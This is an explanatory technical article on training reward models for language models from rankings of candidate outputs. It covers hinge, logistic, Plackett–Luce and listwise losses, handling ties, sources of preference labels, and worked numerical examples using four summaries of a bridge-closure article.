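# Training reward models from rankings of candidate outputs: pairwise and listwise losses, margins, and over-optimisation

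## Learning a score from an order of candidates

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, meant to rise with the quality of the output. Developers of language models use these numbers to choose among outputs and to train other models to produce better ones. Usually nobody can supply correct numbers to train the reward model on, because there is no agreed unit for the quality of an essay or a piece of advice. But people can often rank several outputs for the same prompt, and these rankings are enough to train the reward model.

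Suppose a reader has a newspaper article about a council's decision to close a bridge for repairs, and four summaries of it. Summary A gives the decision, the reason and the date. Summary B leaves out the date. Summary C leaves out both the date and the reason, and includes a quotation from the mayor instead. Summary D names the wrong bridge. Most readers would rank them A, B, C, D without much trouble. Marking each one out of ten is harder, because the reader has to decide whether B is a 7 or an 8, and whether D earns a 2 for its good prose or nothing at all. A reader who gives B a 7 may well give it a 6 later the same day, after reading some better summaries.

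Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores in tests on synthetic tasks. Their labellers instead picked the best of four texts. Showing four texts rather than two saved effort because labellers read the prompt only once.

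The article is the prompt, and the four summaries are candidates, or outputs for the same prompt. A ranking, or ordering, lists candidates from best to worst without indicating how good any of them is. The reward model, also called the scorer, returns a number r(x, y) for prompt x and output y. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built their reward model from a language model that could already write summaries, adding a final layer that outputs a single number.

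A scorer can improve the outputs of a model, called the policy, in two ways. Best-of-n draws n candidates from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It can be estimated by sampling outputs from the new policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old probability. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the new policy gives each of its outputs twice the old probability, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this log-ratio from the score during training, partly to keep the policy from producing outputs too unlike those the reward model was trained on.

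### Grades, binary labels and orderings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Labellers graded the overall quality of outputs from 1 to 7, marked yes or no for whether an output made up facts, gave harmful advice or failed at the task, and ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings and used the other judgements to evaluate the finished models.

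An absolute grade places an output on a scale that covers every prompt, so a 6 for one article should mean the same as a 6 for another. A binary label marks a single output, or a single step within it, as right (1) or wrong (0). These labels are also comparable across prompts, but they are coarse. A check for factual errors would give summaries A, B and C a 1 and summary D a 0, hiding the differences among A, B and C. An ordering keeps those differences but doesn't show how good the summaries are, since one would still rank first even if all four named the wrong bridge. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) makes the same distinction between binary or scalar feedback on the quality of a response and preference feedback on the relative quality of several.

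The word "binary" causes some confusion here because researchers also use it for preference pairs. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, call a choice between two summaries a binary comparison. The two possible values are the two answers to which summary is better. A preference pair is therefore a ranking of length two, and it doesn't show whether either output is right or wrong. Someone who prefers B to C may think both are poor.

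A ranking of K candidates can be split into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four candidates give 6 pairs and nine give 36. These pairs are not independent evidence, because each output appears in K − 1 of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, this repetition made the reward model overfit in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training item prevented the overfitting. It also took less computation, because the model had to process each output only once. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, adds that averaging the loss within each prompt also keeps the prompts with the most candidates from dominating it.

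"Contrastive" also has two uses. In work on representations, a contrastive method trains a network so that its embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents items, are close together for similar items and far apart for dissimilar ones. Contrastive training of a scorer compares whole outputs for the same prompt and adjusts their scores, and its loss has no term for the positions of the outputs' embeddings.

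### Where orderings come from

People are the obvious source of rankings, but they disagree. On four-way choices, where guessing would produce 25% agreement, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on the sentiment of a text and 46% on summaries. Closer supervision helped Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored the results. On two-way choices, their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed among themselves (73%). Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced their training data. So even in a carefully run project, a different labeller might have reversed roughly a quarter of the pairs.

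Annotators can agree and still be wrong, but their accuracy is hard to measure unless a true score exists, as it does in video games. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to watch pairs of recordings of Atari games and pick the better performance. Six workers judged each pair, and the researchers used the most common answer, discarding ties and pairs where "not sure" won. The remaining labels matched the game's score between 63% and 88% of the time.

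Random slips of this sort tend to average out as labels accumulate, but a shortcut that many labellers share does not. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisation policies had learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying. They also suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm a summary's accuracy.

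All of this also applies to images. For *HiLLIE*, a system that brightens dark photographs, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked three annotators to compare two versions of the same photograph on first impression, and took the majority vote. They chose comparisons over scores for individual images because people's scores are unstable.

A program can also compute the order. If somebody has written a reference answer, a metric can measure how closely each candidate resembles it, and sorting by the metric produces a ranking with very little effort. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a candidate shares with a human-written summary, and the summarisation method BRIO orders its candidates this way. The ranking can only be as good as the metric. Summary D might share nearly every word with the reference except the name of the bridge, and still score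 very well. In a project by Stiennon and colleagues, ROUGE stopped being informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with their labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance, on summaries from the policy they had trained with human feedback.

Users of deployed systems supply judgements without being asked. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) started from a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. A language model read each user's next message and sorted it into one of five levels, from explicit rejection of the previous response to explicit satisfaction with it. Dropping the neutral level left 186,000 responses in four ordered grades. These grades fall between an absolute grade and an ordering. Each applies to a single output, and outputs for different prompts share the scale,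 but the training method assumes only that a 3 is better than a 2, not that the steps are equal.

This feedback is plentiful overall, but each conversation contains little of it. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no view of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. To find more positive examples, Peng and colleagues counted a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement. That is a reasonable guess, although a user may also ask one because the answer was unclear.

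Users can also be wrong. Some complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, and a scorer trained on those complaints learns that refusing is bad. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 such labels, a tiny fraction of the data. Without the corrections, the accuracy of the smaller of their two scorers fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on test items where refusing was better, but rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on items where a helpful answer was better. The bad labels had shifted the scorer's boundary between refusing and answering, rather than making it worse on both kinds of item.

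Between 2019 and 2023, several groups produced candidates in a way that determined their order, so nobody had to judge them. The Atari study by Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, a method that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations (recordings of an agent attempting a task). In most of the experiments, the researchers ranked the recordings by true score. In one, they ranked them by time of recording instead, assuming that a learner's later attempts are better, and on simulated robots this worked about as well at most levels of demonstration quality. On a hopping robot, T-REX continued to perform well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. With the crowd workers' noisier rankings, it still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight Atari games.

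Later that year, three of the same researchers published D-REX, which generated the worse examples itself (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*). They trained a policy to imitate a demonstrator, then made it act at random some fraction of the time and ranked its recordings lower as that fraction rose. The method depends on more noise producing worse behaviour, and in tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, average performance fell almost steadily as noise rose. Individual recordings can break the pattern even when the average falls steadily, so some of the pairs must still have been wrong. The final policies beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong, where the policy averaged −9.5 points against 14.0 for the best demonstration. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a later paper on learning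 from demonstrators of mixed skill, argues that performance may not decline steadily with noise in more complex domains.

ALMoST applied the idea to language models. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, assumed that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt writes better responses. They ranked responses from five versions of the LLaMA language model by which version had written them. The versions ranged from one with 30 billion parameters and a carefully written prompt down to one with 7 billion parameters and a single example conversation. The researchers concede that these assumptions are "often wrong", so they filtered the data heavily. Five responses to each of 10,000 queries could yield 100,000 pairs, but the final training set held 13,000. One filter kept a pair only if a second scorer, trained on data from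 the question-and-answer site StackExchange, gave the two responses the same order, so the method still relied partly on human judgement. The scorer trained on the filtered pairs picked the better response in 76% of 221 test items on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a respectable result given that nobody had read the responses to rank them.

Anything that distinguishes a large model's text from a small model's will predict an order made this way, whether or not it relates to quality. Kim and colleagues noticed this problem with length. Better responses were usually longer, and a scorer trained only on pairs with a longer winner would have learned to reward length. Their filter therefore also let in shorter winners, as long as they were not unusually short. By 2025 developers could instead prompt a language model to read the responses and judge them, a more direct method that *An Overview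 of Large Language Models for Statisticians* lists among the standard approaches.

### Descent from information retrieval

The same problem arose in search engines well before chatbots, with a query in place of the prompt and documents in place of the candidates. Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer, in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (1999), proposed learning a function that maps each object to a single utility value when the training data contain only ordered categories. Their companion chapter, *Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression* (1999), trained that function by classifying pairs of objects, and on a retrieval task with more than two ranks it beat both plain classification and plain regression. In 2002 Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, replaced expensive relevance judgements by experts with the clicks of ordinary users. Clicks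 are biased, though, because people tend to click on whatever is at the top. Joachims, Granka and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), tracked users' eye movements and compared clicks with manual judgements. They found clicks hard to interpret as absolute judgements of a page, but reasonably accurate on average as evidence that one result was better than another. RankNet, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2005, used a neural network as the scorer and turned the difference between two scores into a probability that one document is better. Stiennon and colleagues trace their own reward modelling to this literature. Reward modelling differs from search in that a policy in training writes new outputs in response to the scores, whereas a search engine sorts documents that already exist.

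### The four summaries with scores

Suppose that a scorer, partway through its training, gives the four bridge summaries these scores: 2.0 for A, 1.8 for B, 1.9 for C and 0.5 for D. The true order is A, B, C, D, so B and C are the wrong way round. The ranking contains six pairs:

| Better candidate | Worse candidate | Lead of the better candidate | Order of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.2 | right |
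| A | C | 0.1 | right |
| A | D | 1.5 | right |
| B | C | −0.1 | wrong |
| B | D | 1.3 | right |
| C | D | 1.4 | right |

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons (ones kept back from training) that a scorer puts in the right order. If these six pairs were the held-out set, the scorer's accuracy would be five out of six, or 83%. Best-of-n with all four candidates would return A, so the mistake would not affect the output. If the policy produced only B, C and D, best-of-n would return C, and the reader would get the mayor's quotation instead of the reason for the closure.

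Training has to lift B above C, but how it should treat the five pairs already in order is less clear. A scores only 0.1 above C, a lead that a small change in the scorer could erase, while B scores 1.3 above D. Both pairs are two places apart in the ranking, but the ranking doesn't specify how large either lead should be, so whoever designs the loss has to decide.

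## Pairwise losses: hinge and logistic

A pairwise loss is a penalty that depends only on the better candidate's lead, s_better − s_worse. Training adjusts the scorer's parameters to reduce the total penalty over all pairs. The two standard choices, the hinge loss and the logistic loss, differ mainly in how they penalise a pair already in the right order, such as B and D.

### The hinge loss

The hinge loss on a pair is

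max(0, s_worse − s_better + m)

where m is the margin, a positive number that the developer chooses. With a margin of 1, a lead of 0.2 costs 0.8 and any lead of 1 or more costs nothing. The simplest version uses the same margin for every pair, though some developers vary it with the distance in rank or the strength of the preference.

The loss needs a margin because, if m were zero, a scorer could reach zero loss by giving every output the same score. The exact size of the margin matters less if the scores are unbounded, because a scorer that satisfies a margin of 1 can satisfy a margin of 2 by doubling all its scores.

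While the lead is below m, the derivative of the loss is −1 with respect to the better score and +1 with respect to the worse one. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the better score and lowers the worse one, with equal strength whether the lead is 0.9 or −5. Once the lead passes m, both derivatives are zero and the pair has no further effect.

### The logistic loss

The logistic loss comes from a probability model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. In the Bradley–Terry model each item i has a positive strength p_i, and the probability that i beats j in a comparison is

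P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An item three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three comparisons in four. Strengths have to be positive but a neural network can output any number, so the network's score s_i stands for the logarithm of the strength, and p_i = e^(s_i). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(s_i) gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)) = σ(s_i − s_j)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. Solving for the lead gives s_i − s_j = log(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds that i wins. A lead of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% chance of winning, and a lead of 1.5 to 82%. Chess ratings on the Elo system follow the same model in different units, with a lead of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points.

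The best scores, by the usual statistical standard of maximum likelihood, are the ones that make the recorded preferences most probable. If the judgements are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into something to minimise. Each pair then contributes

−log σ(s_better − s_worse)

which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also gives in the equivalent form log(1 + e^(s_worse − s_better)). The textbook warns that maximising the average probability would be a different objective from maximising the average log-probability. Only the logarithm makes a confident mistake very expensive.

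The derivative of the logistic loss is −σ(s_worse − s_better) with respect to the better score and +σ(s_worse − s_better) with respect to the worse score. Both have a magnitude equal to the probability that the scorer gives to the wrong outcome. At a lead of −5 this magnitude is 0.993, almost as large as the hinge's. It falls to 0.5 when the scores are equal and to 0.007 at a lead of 5, but it never reaches zero.

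### The six pairs again

With a margin of 1, the four bridge summaries (A at 2.0, B at 1.8, C at 1.9 and D at 0.5) give these losses and pushes:

| Pair | Lead | Hinge loss | Hinge push | Logistic loss | Logistic push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| A over C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.644 | 0.48 |
| A over D | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.201 | 0.18 |
| B over C | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.744 | 0.52 |
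| B over D | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.241 | 0.21 |
| C over D | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.220 | 0.20 |

The hinge losses sum to 2.8, all from three active pairs. The logistic losses sum to about 2.65, and a quarter of that comes from the three pairs involving D, in which the preferred output already scores well above the other.

Each summary appears in three pairs, and the pushes on it add up. Suppose that training could move the four scores freely, and took one step of 0.1 times the total push:

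| Summary | Total push, hinge | Score after the step | Total push, logistic | Score after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 2.20 | +1.11 | 2.11 |
| B | 0 | 1.80 | +0.29 | 1.83 |
| C | −2 | 1.70 | −0.80 | 1.82 |
| D | 0 | 0.50 | −0.59 | 0.44 |

Both losses correct the order of B and C in a single step, mostly by lowering C's score. Under the hinge loss, B's score doesn't change, because the pair with A lowers it by as much as the pair with C raises it. The logistic loss also lowers D's score, although D was already in the right place. In a real scorer, the scores can't change independently because they all depend on the same parameters, so a step that lowers C's score may also lower the scores of similar summaries of other articles.

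The hinge loss is still above zero. For it to be zero on all six pairs, each summary must score at least 1 higher than the next, which puts A at least 3 above D. The current gap between A and D is 1.5.

### What the size of a lead records

Suppose that many readers compare B and C, and three quarters of them prefer B. The average logistic loss is then lowest when the scorer gives B a 75% chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of log 3, or about 1.1. *Mind the Gap* (2026) states more generally that, if nothing restricts the scorer, the lead that minimises the logistic loss is the log-odds of the preference. The average hinge loss with a margin of 1 is lowest at a lead of 1, whether 51% or 99% of readers prefer B. It therefore recovers which summary the majority prefers but not the size of the majority, which the logistic loss can also recover.

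Developers can record the size of a majority in a single label. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) replaces the win-or-lose label with a fraction Z between 0 and 1. The loss is then Z times the loss for a win plus (1 − Z) times the loss for a defeat. With either hinge or logistic loss, one label of 0.75 for B has the same effect as averaging the losses from three votes for B and one against.

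The result needs many votes on both sides, though, and most preference datasets record one judgement per pair. If nobody prefers C to B, the best estimate of the odds in favour of B is infinite. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give the exact condition for finite estimates, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. Finite estimates exist unless the items can be divided into two groups so that one group's members won every comparison between the groups. A single ranking never meets this condition. If A is ranked above B, C and D, then A alone forms one group, the rest form the other, and A has won all three comparisons between them.

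Statisticians call data of this kind separable. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 put the four summaries in the right order with even gaps, and the pairwise logistic losses sum to 1.24. Doubling every score cuts the sum to 0.42, and multiplying every score by ten cuts it to about 0.0001. All three sets of scores have the same ranking accuracy, but scaling the scores up always lowers the loss, so it has no minimum at any finite scores.

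In practice, the gaps depend on when training stops. For a single pair that starts with equal scores and takes steps of 0.1 times the push, the lead is about 2.9 after 100 steps, 5.3 after 1,000 and 7.6 after 10,000, even though the preference has not changed. A penalty on large leads also keeps the gap finite, but the gap then depends on the strength of the penalty. Adding 0.05 times the square of the lead to the loss on this pair makes the lead settle at about 1.6. With 0.005 times the square, it settles at about 3.4.

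Statisticians have used penalties for this purpose for some time. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) adds a penalty to the likelihood so that a unique estimate exists even when Ford's condition fails. In reward modelling, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty, preference probabilities drifting towards 1, as a common failure of Bradley–Terry models. It adds a term that penalises the lead more heavily as the probability approaches 1, and proves that the resulting loss has a single finite minimum. The proof assumes that the predicted probability for a pair can take any value, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained network will reach that minimum.

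How much this matters for a large scorer depends on how contradictory its data are. Different prompts share parameters, so opposite judgements on similar outputs limit each other's effect on the scores, and the leads can then carry some information about the strength of preferences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough annotated comparisons the estimated scores converge to the true ones, apart from a constant added to all of them. It also recommends comparing outputs that are fairly close in quality. Because the lead is a log-odds, misjudging a probability by half a percentage point shifts it by only 0.02 around 50%, but by 0.7 between 99% and 99.5%.

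The labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had been equally contentious, about 84% of labellers would have sided with the majority on each pair, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.6 between the two outputs' scores under the logistic loss. If a reward model typically gives differences of 5 on such data, the cause is more likely to be too much training than stronger preferences among the labellers.

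Overconfidence of this sort hardly affects ranking accuracy, so developers who track only accuracy can miss it, but it does raise the loss on held-out pairs. If the majority is 75% on every pair, a scorer that predicts 75% has an average loss of 0.56. A scorer that ranks every pair the same way but predicts 99% has an average loss of 1.16, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving all outputs the same score.

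### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Maximum likelihood treated the judgements as independent, but pairs from one ranking are not. Six yes-or-no judgements on four summaries have 64 possible outcomes, but only 24 correspond to a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking of four therefore carries at most 4.6 bits of information rather than 6, and a ranking of nine at most 18.5 rather than 36. Because pairs from one ranking can't contradict each other, they are always separable.

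This helps to explain why Ouyang and colleagues saw overfitting until they stopped shuffling their pairs. With nine outputs per prompt, a single pass through the shuffled data could use each output in eight separate updates, almost as if the model had made eight passes. Grouping the pairs by prompt cut this to one update, and brought much better accuracy and a much lower loss on held-out data. The loss for each prompt is the average over its pairs:

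−(1 / number of pairs) × the sum of log σ(s_better − s_worse)

For the bridge summaries this comes to 2.65 / 6, or 0.44.

OpenAI's InstructGPT reward model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, in batches of 64 prompts with up to 2,304 comparisons. Changing the learning rate by as much as 50% made little difference, but the model quickly overfitted on a second pass through the data, and its held-out loss clearly worsened. One would expect this from the logistic loss, which keeps pushing scores apart however far apart they already are, although memorising individual outputs would look much the same. Instead of splitting each ranking into pairs, one can fit the whole ranking at once with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists.

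### The logistic loss in current use

Developers have mostly settled on the plain logistic loss. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built reward models from about 80,000 pairs and found that the logistic loss consistently did better than several alternatives, including a hinge loss. That October, their models ranked first and seventh on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The researchers credit much of this success to careful data selection, so the comparison is good evidence about clean datasets but weaker evidence about noisy ones.

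A year later, NVIDIA used the same logistic loss to train the reward model that scored its reasoning models' answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Nemotron-Cascade*). The team added a linear layer that outputs the score to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model with 72 billion parameters, and trained the result on 82,000 preference pairs. As with InstructGPT, one pass through the data worked best. Reward models built the same way from smaller Qwen2.5 models scored lower on RewardBench. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 92.0, compared with 95.2 for the largest.

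Wang and colleagues put more of their effort into the pairs. They wanted some in which a strong model had written the worse response and a weaker model the better one, since a scorer can tell ordinary pairs of strong and weak outputs apart too easily. Such easy pairs contribute little to training under the logistic loss, because the gradient shrinks as the score gap in favour of the better response grows. Asking strong models for subtly wrong answers didn't work. Instead, the team had another model rewrite the prompt so that it was slightly off topic, and then paired the strong model's answer to the altered prompt with the weaker model's answer to the original.

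The final scores had no lower bound, so no fixed number was certain to be low enough to penalise answers that mixed other languages into English. The researchers instead gave those answers the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

### Ties

Readers often find two outputs equally good, but neither loss can represent a tie. The usual solution is to discard the pair. OpenAI encouraged its labellers to mark ties, then dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model. Wang and colleagues removed the pairs that annotators had rated as similar from one of their data sources, reducing it from 40,000 pairs to 36,000. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), a scorer for prompts with images as well as text, also excluded near-equal pairs, on the grounds that they make the training signal ambiguous.

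Discarding ties is easy, but it loses direct evidence that two scores should be close and removes comparisons that would keep score gaps small. An alternative is to count a tie as half a win and half a defeat. Butler and Whelan note that this breaks the model's assumption of two possible outcomes, but can work well if the aim is to estimate strengths rather than probabilities. With the logistic loss, a tie counted this way has its lowest loss when the two scores are equal, so it pulls them together whatever the gap. With the hinge loss and a margin of 1, the two halves cancel out whenever the scores are within 1 of each other, so the tie has an effect only when the gap is larger.

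Statisticians have also extended the Bradley–Terry model to give ties their own probability. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 version, i beats j with probability p_i / (p_i + θp_j), where θ is greater than 1, and the remaining probability goes to ties. If θ is 2, two equal items each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. At a lead of 1.5, like A's over D, the stronger item wins 69% of the time, loses 10% and ties 21%. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley--Terry Models with Ties* (2024) uses this version to rank local areas by their rates of honour-based abuse, because judges sometimes can't distinguish two areas.

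*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that Rao and Kupper's change shifts the Bradley–Terry curve. The loss on a clear win becomes −log σ(s_better − s_worse − log θ), which is the logistic loss with a constant margin. Allowing for ties therefore gives a statistical reason for the margin, because people who could have declared a tie and didn't probably saw a noticeable difference. Davidson's 1970 model instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. It keeps the Bradley–Terry odds of winning versus losing and adds no margin.

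*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from training with a tie model, but had no dataset in which people had marked the ties, because collecting one is slow and expensive. Jiang, Scherz and Goetz (2025) have since produced one for patents in *Towards Better Evaluation for Generated Patent Claims*. It contains 1,228 comparisons between machine-written patent claims, the passages that define what a patent protects. Patent experts judged about three in ten of the pairs to be equal, which is far too many to discard comfortably.

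Jiang and colleagues kept the ties by giving them a loss of their own. When one set of claims is better, the scorer trains on an ordinary hinge loss with a constant margin m. When the two are equal, the loss is

max(0, |s_B − s_C| − n)

where n is a tolerance. Scores within n of each other cost nothing, and a wider gap costs more the wider it is, whichever score is higher. Their scorer outputs numbers between 0 and 1, so the margin has to be well below 1, unlike in the bridge example. It agreed with the experts more closely than any of the existing metrics they tested, on all five criteria. Those metrics had not trained on patent experts' judgements, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the tolerance band.

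If the reader of the bridge article had called summaries B and C equal, a loss with a tolerance of 0.2 would have been zero, because their scores of 1.8 and 1.9 differ by 0.1. The half-and-half logistic loss would still have pulled the scores together, but with a gradient of magnitude only 0.025 on each.

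## Listwise losses: fitting the whole ranking at once

A listwise loss is a single penalty computed from the scores of every candidate in a ranking. The standard one comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which combines Duncan Luce's 1959 theory of choice with Robin Plackett's 1975 work on the probabilities of orderings. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices, each made from the remaining candidates. Splitting a ranking of four candidates into pairs instead treats it as six independent judgements, even though they aren't independent.

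### The Plackett–Luce likelihood

Suppose that the reader of the bridge article picks the best of the four summaries and sets it aside, then picks the best of the other three, and then the better of the last two. As in the Bradley–Terry model, each candidate has a strength of e^s, where s is its score. The probability of picking a candidate is its share of the total strength that remains. If the candidates are numbered from best to worst, the probability of the whole ranking is the product, for k from 1 to K, of

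e^(s_k) / (e^(s_k) + e^(s_(k+1)) + … + e^(s_K))

The last factor is always 1, because only one candidate remains. The loss is minus the logarithm of the product, so it is a sum with one term per choice. With two candidates, the product reduces to e^(s_1) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2)), which equals σ(s_1 − s_2), the Bradley–Terry probability.

The scores from the running example (2.0 for A, 1.8 for B, 1.9 for C and 0.5 for D) give:

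| Choice | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A from A, B, C and D | 0.34 | 1.08 |
| B from B, C and D | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| C from C and D | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The total loss is 2.17, and the probability of the reader's ranking is 11.4%. Equal scores would give each of the 24 possible rankings a probability of 4.2% and a loss of 3.18. The scorer's own order, A, C, B, D, has a probability of only 12.4%, because the scores of B and C are so close.

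In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) fit rewards with this loss and describe an equivalent way to generate rankings, which is to add independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and then sort. Each candidate gets one draw, which affects all its comparisons. A high draw for A makes it more likely to beat each of B, C and D, so the three results are not independent. The difference between two Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, so the probability that B ranks above C is still σ(s_B − s_C), whatever other candidates are present. This is why the logistic loss on split pairs can recover the right scores even though it wrongly assumes the pairs are independent.

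The formula also covers incomplete rankings, because the product stops after the last recorded choice (*Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, 2026). If a label gives only the best of four outputs, like those Ziegler and colleagues collected, the product has only its first factor. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) notes that a single term of this loss has the same form as InfoNCE, a standard loss for training representations.

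### How the gradient differs from that of split pairs

Each choice pushes up the score of the chosen candidate by 1 minus its probability, and pushes down the score of every other remaining candidate by that candidate's probability. The total pushes on the four summaries are:

| Summary | Plackett–Luce loss | Logistic loss on split pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.66 | +1.11 |
| B | +0.30 | +0.29 |
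| C | −0.57 | −0.80 |
| D | −0.39 | −0.59 |

The Plackett–Luce pushes have the same directions as those from the split pairs, but are smaller overall. A step of 0.1 times the push leaves B at 1.83, just below C at 1.84, whereas the same step on the split pairs put B ahead. A higher learning rate compensates for the smaller pushes.

The two losses also distribute the push differently along the list. When the scores are equal, split pairs push the four summaries symmetrically, by +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Plackett–Luce pushes them by +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, because the top summary takes part in only one choice and the bottom summary loses all three.

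For the same reason, the effect of misplacing a candidate depends on whether the scorer overrates or underrates it. If the scorer overrates D, giving it 3.0 instead of 0.5, all three terms rise because D is a rival in every choice. They become 1.69, 1.69 and 1.39, for a total of 4.77. If the scorer instead underrates A, giving it −1.0, the total is almost the same (4.78), but only the first term changes.

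Labelling mistakes have a similar asymmetry, in that the Plackett–Luce loss protects more against a bad output listed too high than against a good one listed too low. If the reader accidentally lists A last, the loss pushes A down in all three choices, by a total of 1.63, compared with 1.89 for split pairs. If the reader accidentally lists D first, the loss pushes D up by only 0.92, compared with 2.41 for split pairs, and the remaining choices among A, B and C are still correct.

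### ListMLE, ListNet and LambdaRank

Researchers working on search engines developed several listwise losses between 2006 and 2008. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, brought them together to train language models. ListMLE is another name for the Plackett–Luce loss. Because it uses only the order, it gives the same loss for quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 as for labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, as Liu and colleagues note. It penalises a low score most heavily when the candidate should have beaten strong rivals.

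ListNet compares two probability distributions over which candidate comes first. The scorer's distribution for the bridge summaries is 34%, 28%, 31% and 8%. The target distribution has to be computed from numerical labels. When only a ranking is available, Liu and colleagues label each candidate with the share of comparisons it wins, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. For A to D this gives 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, and dividing by their total gives targets of 44%, 31%, 19% and 6%. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions match. The largest error here is in C's probability, which is 12 percentage points too high. Swapping two candidates that are both unlikely to come first would add very little to the loss.

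For a single ranking, ListMLE has no minimum, like the pairwise logistic loss, because scaling up correctly ordered scores always lowers the loss. ListNet has a minimum, which here puts A 0.34 above B, B 0.51 above C and C 1.10 above D. Those gaps come from the rule that turned ranks into labels, not from anything the reader expressed.

LambdaRank and its later version, LambdaLoss, keep the pairwise logistic loss but weight each pair by how much a ranking metric would change if the two candidates swapped places in the scorer's current order. The usual metric is discounted cumulative gain, which adds up the candidates' values and gives less weight to those lower in the list. A candidate with label ψ in position t adds (2^ψ − 1) / log(1 + t).

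With the labels above and logarithms to base 2, the pair A and D has a weight of 0.42, while B and C, the only pair in the wrong order, has a weight of 0.03. Nearly 90% of the total push comes from the three pairs that include A. The loss lowers B's score slightly, although it lowers C's more. This weighting makes sense for a search page or for best-of-n, where the top of the list matters most, but less sense for reinforcement learning, which also uses the scores of middling outputs.

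### Near-duplicates and cycles

In the Plackett–Luce model, the odds of picking A over B are e^(s_A − s_B) in any set that contains both, because the denominators cancel. The model therefore assumes that the odds between two candidates don't depend on which others are present, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

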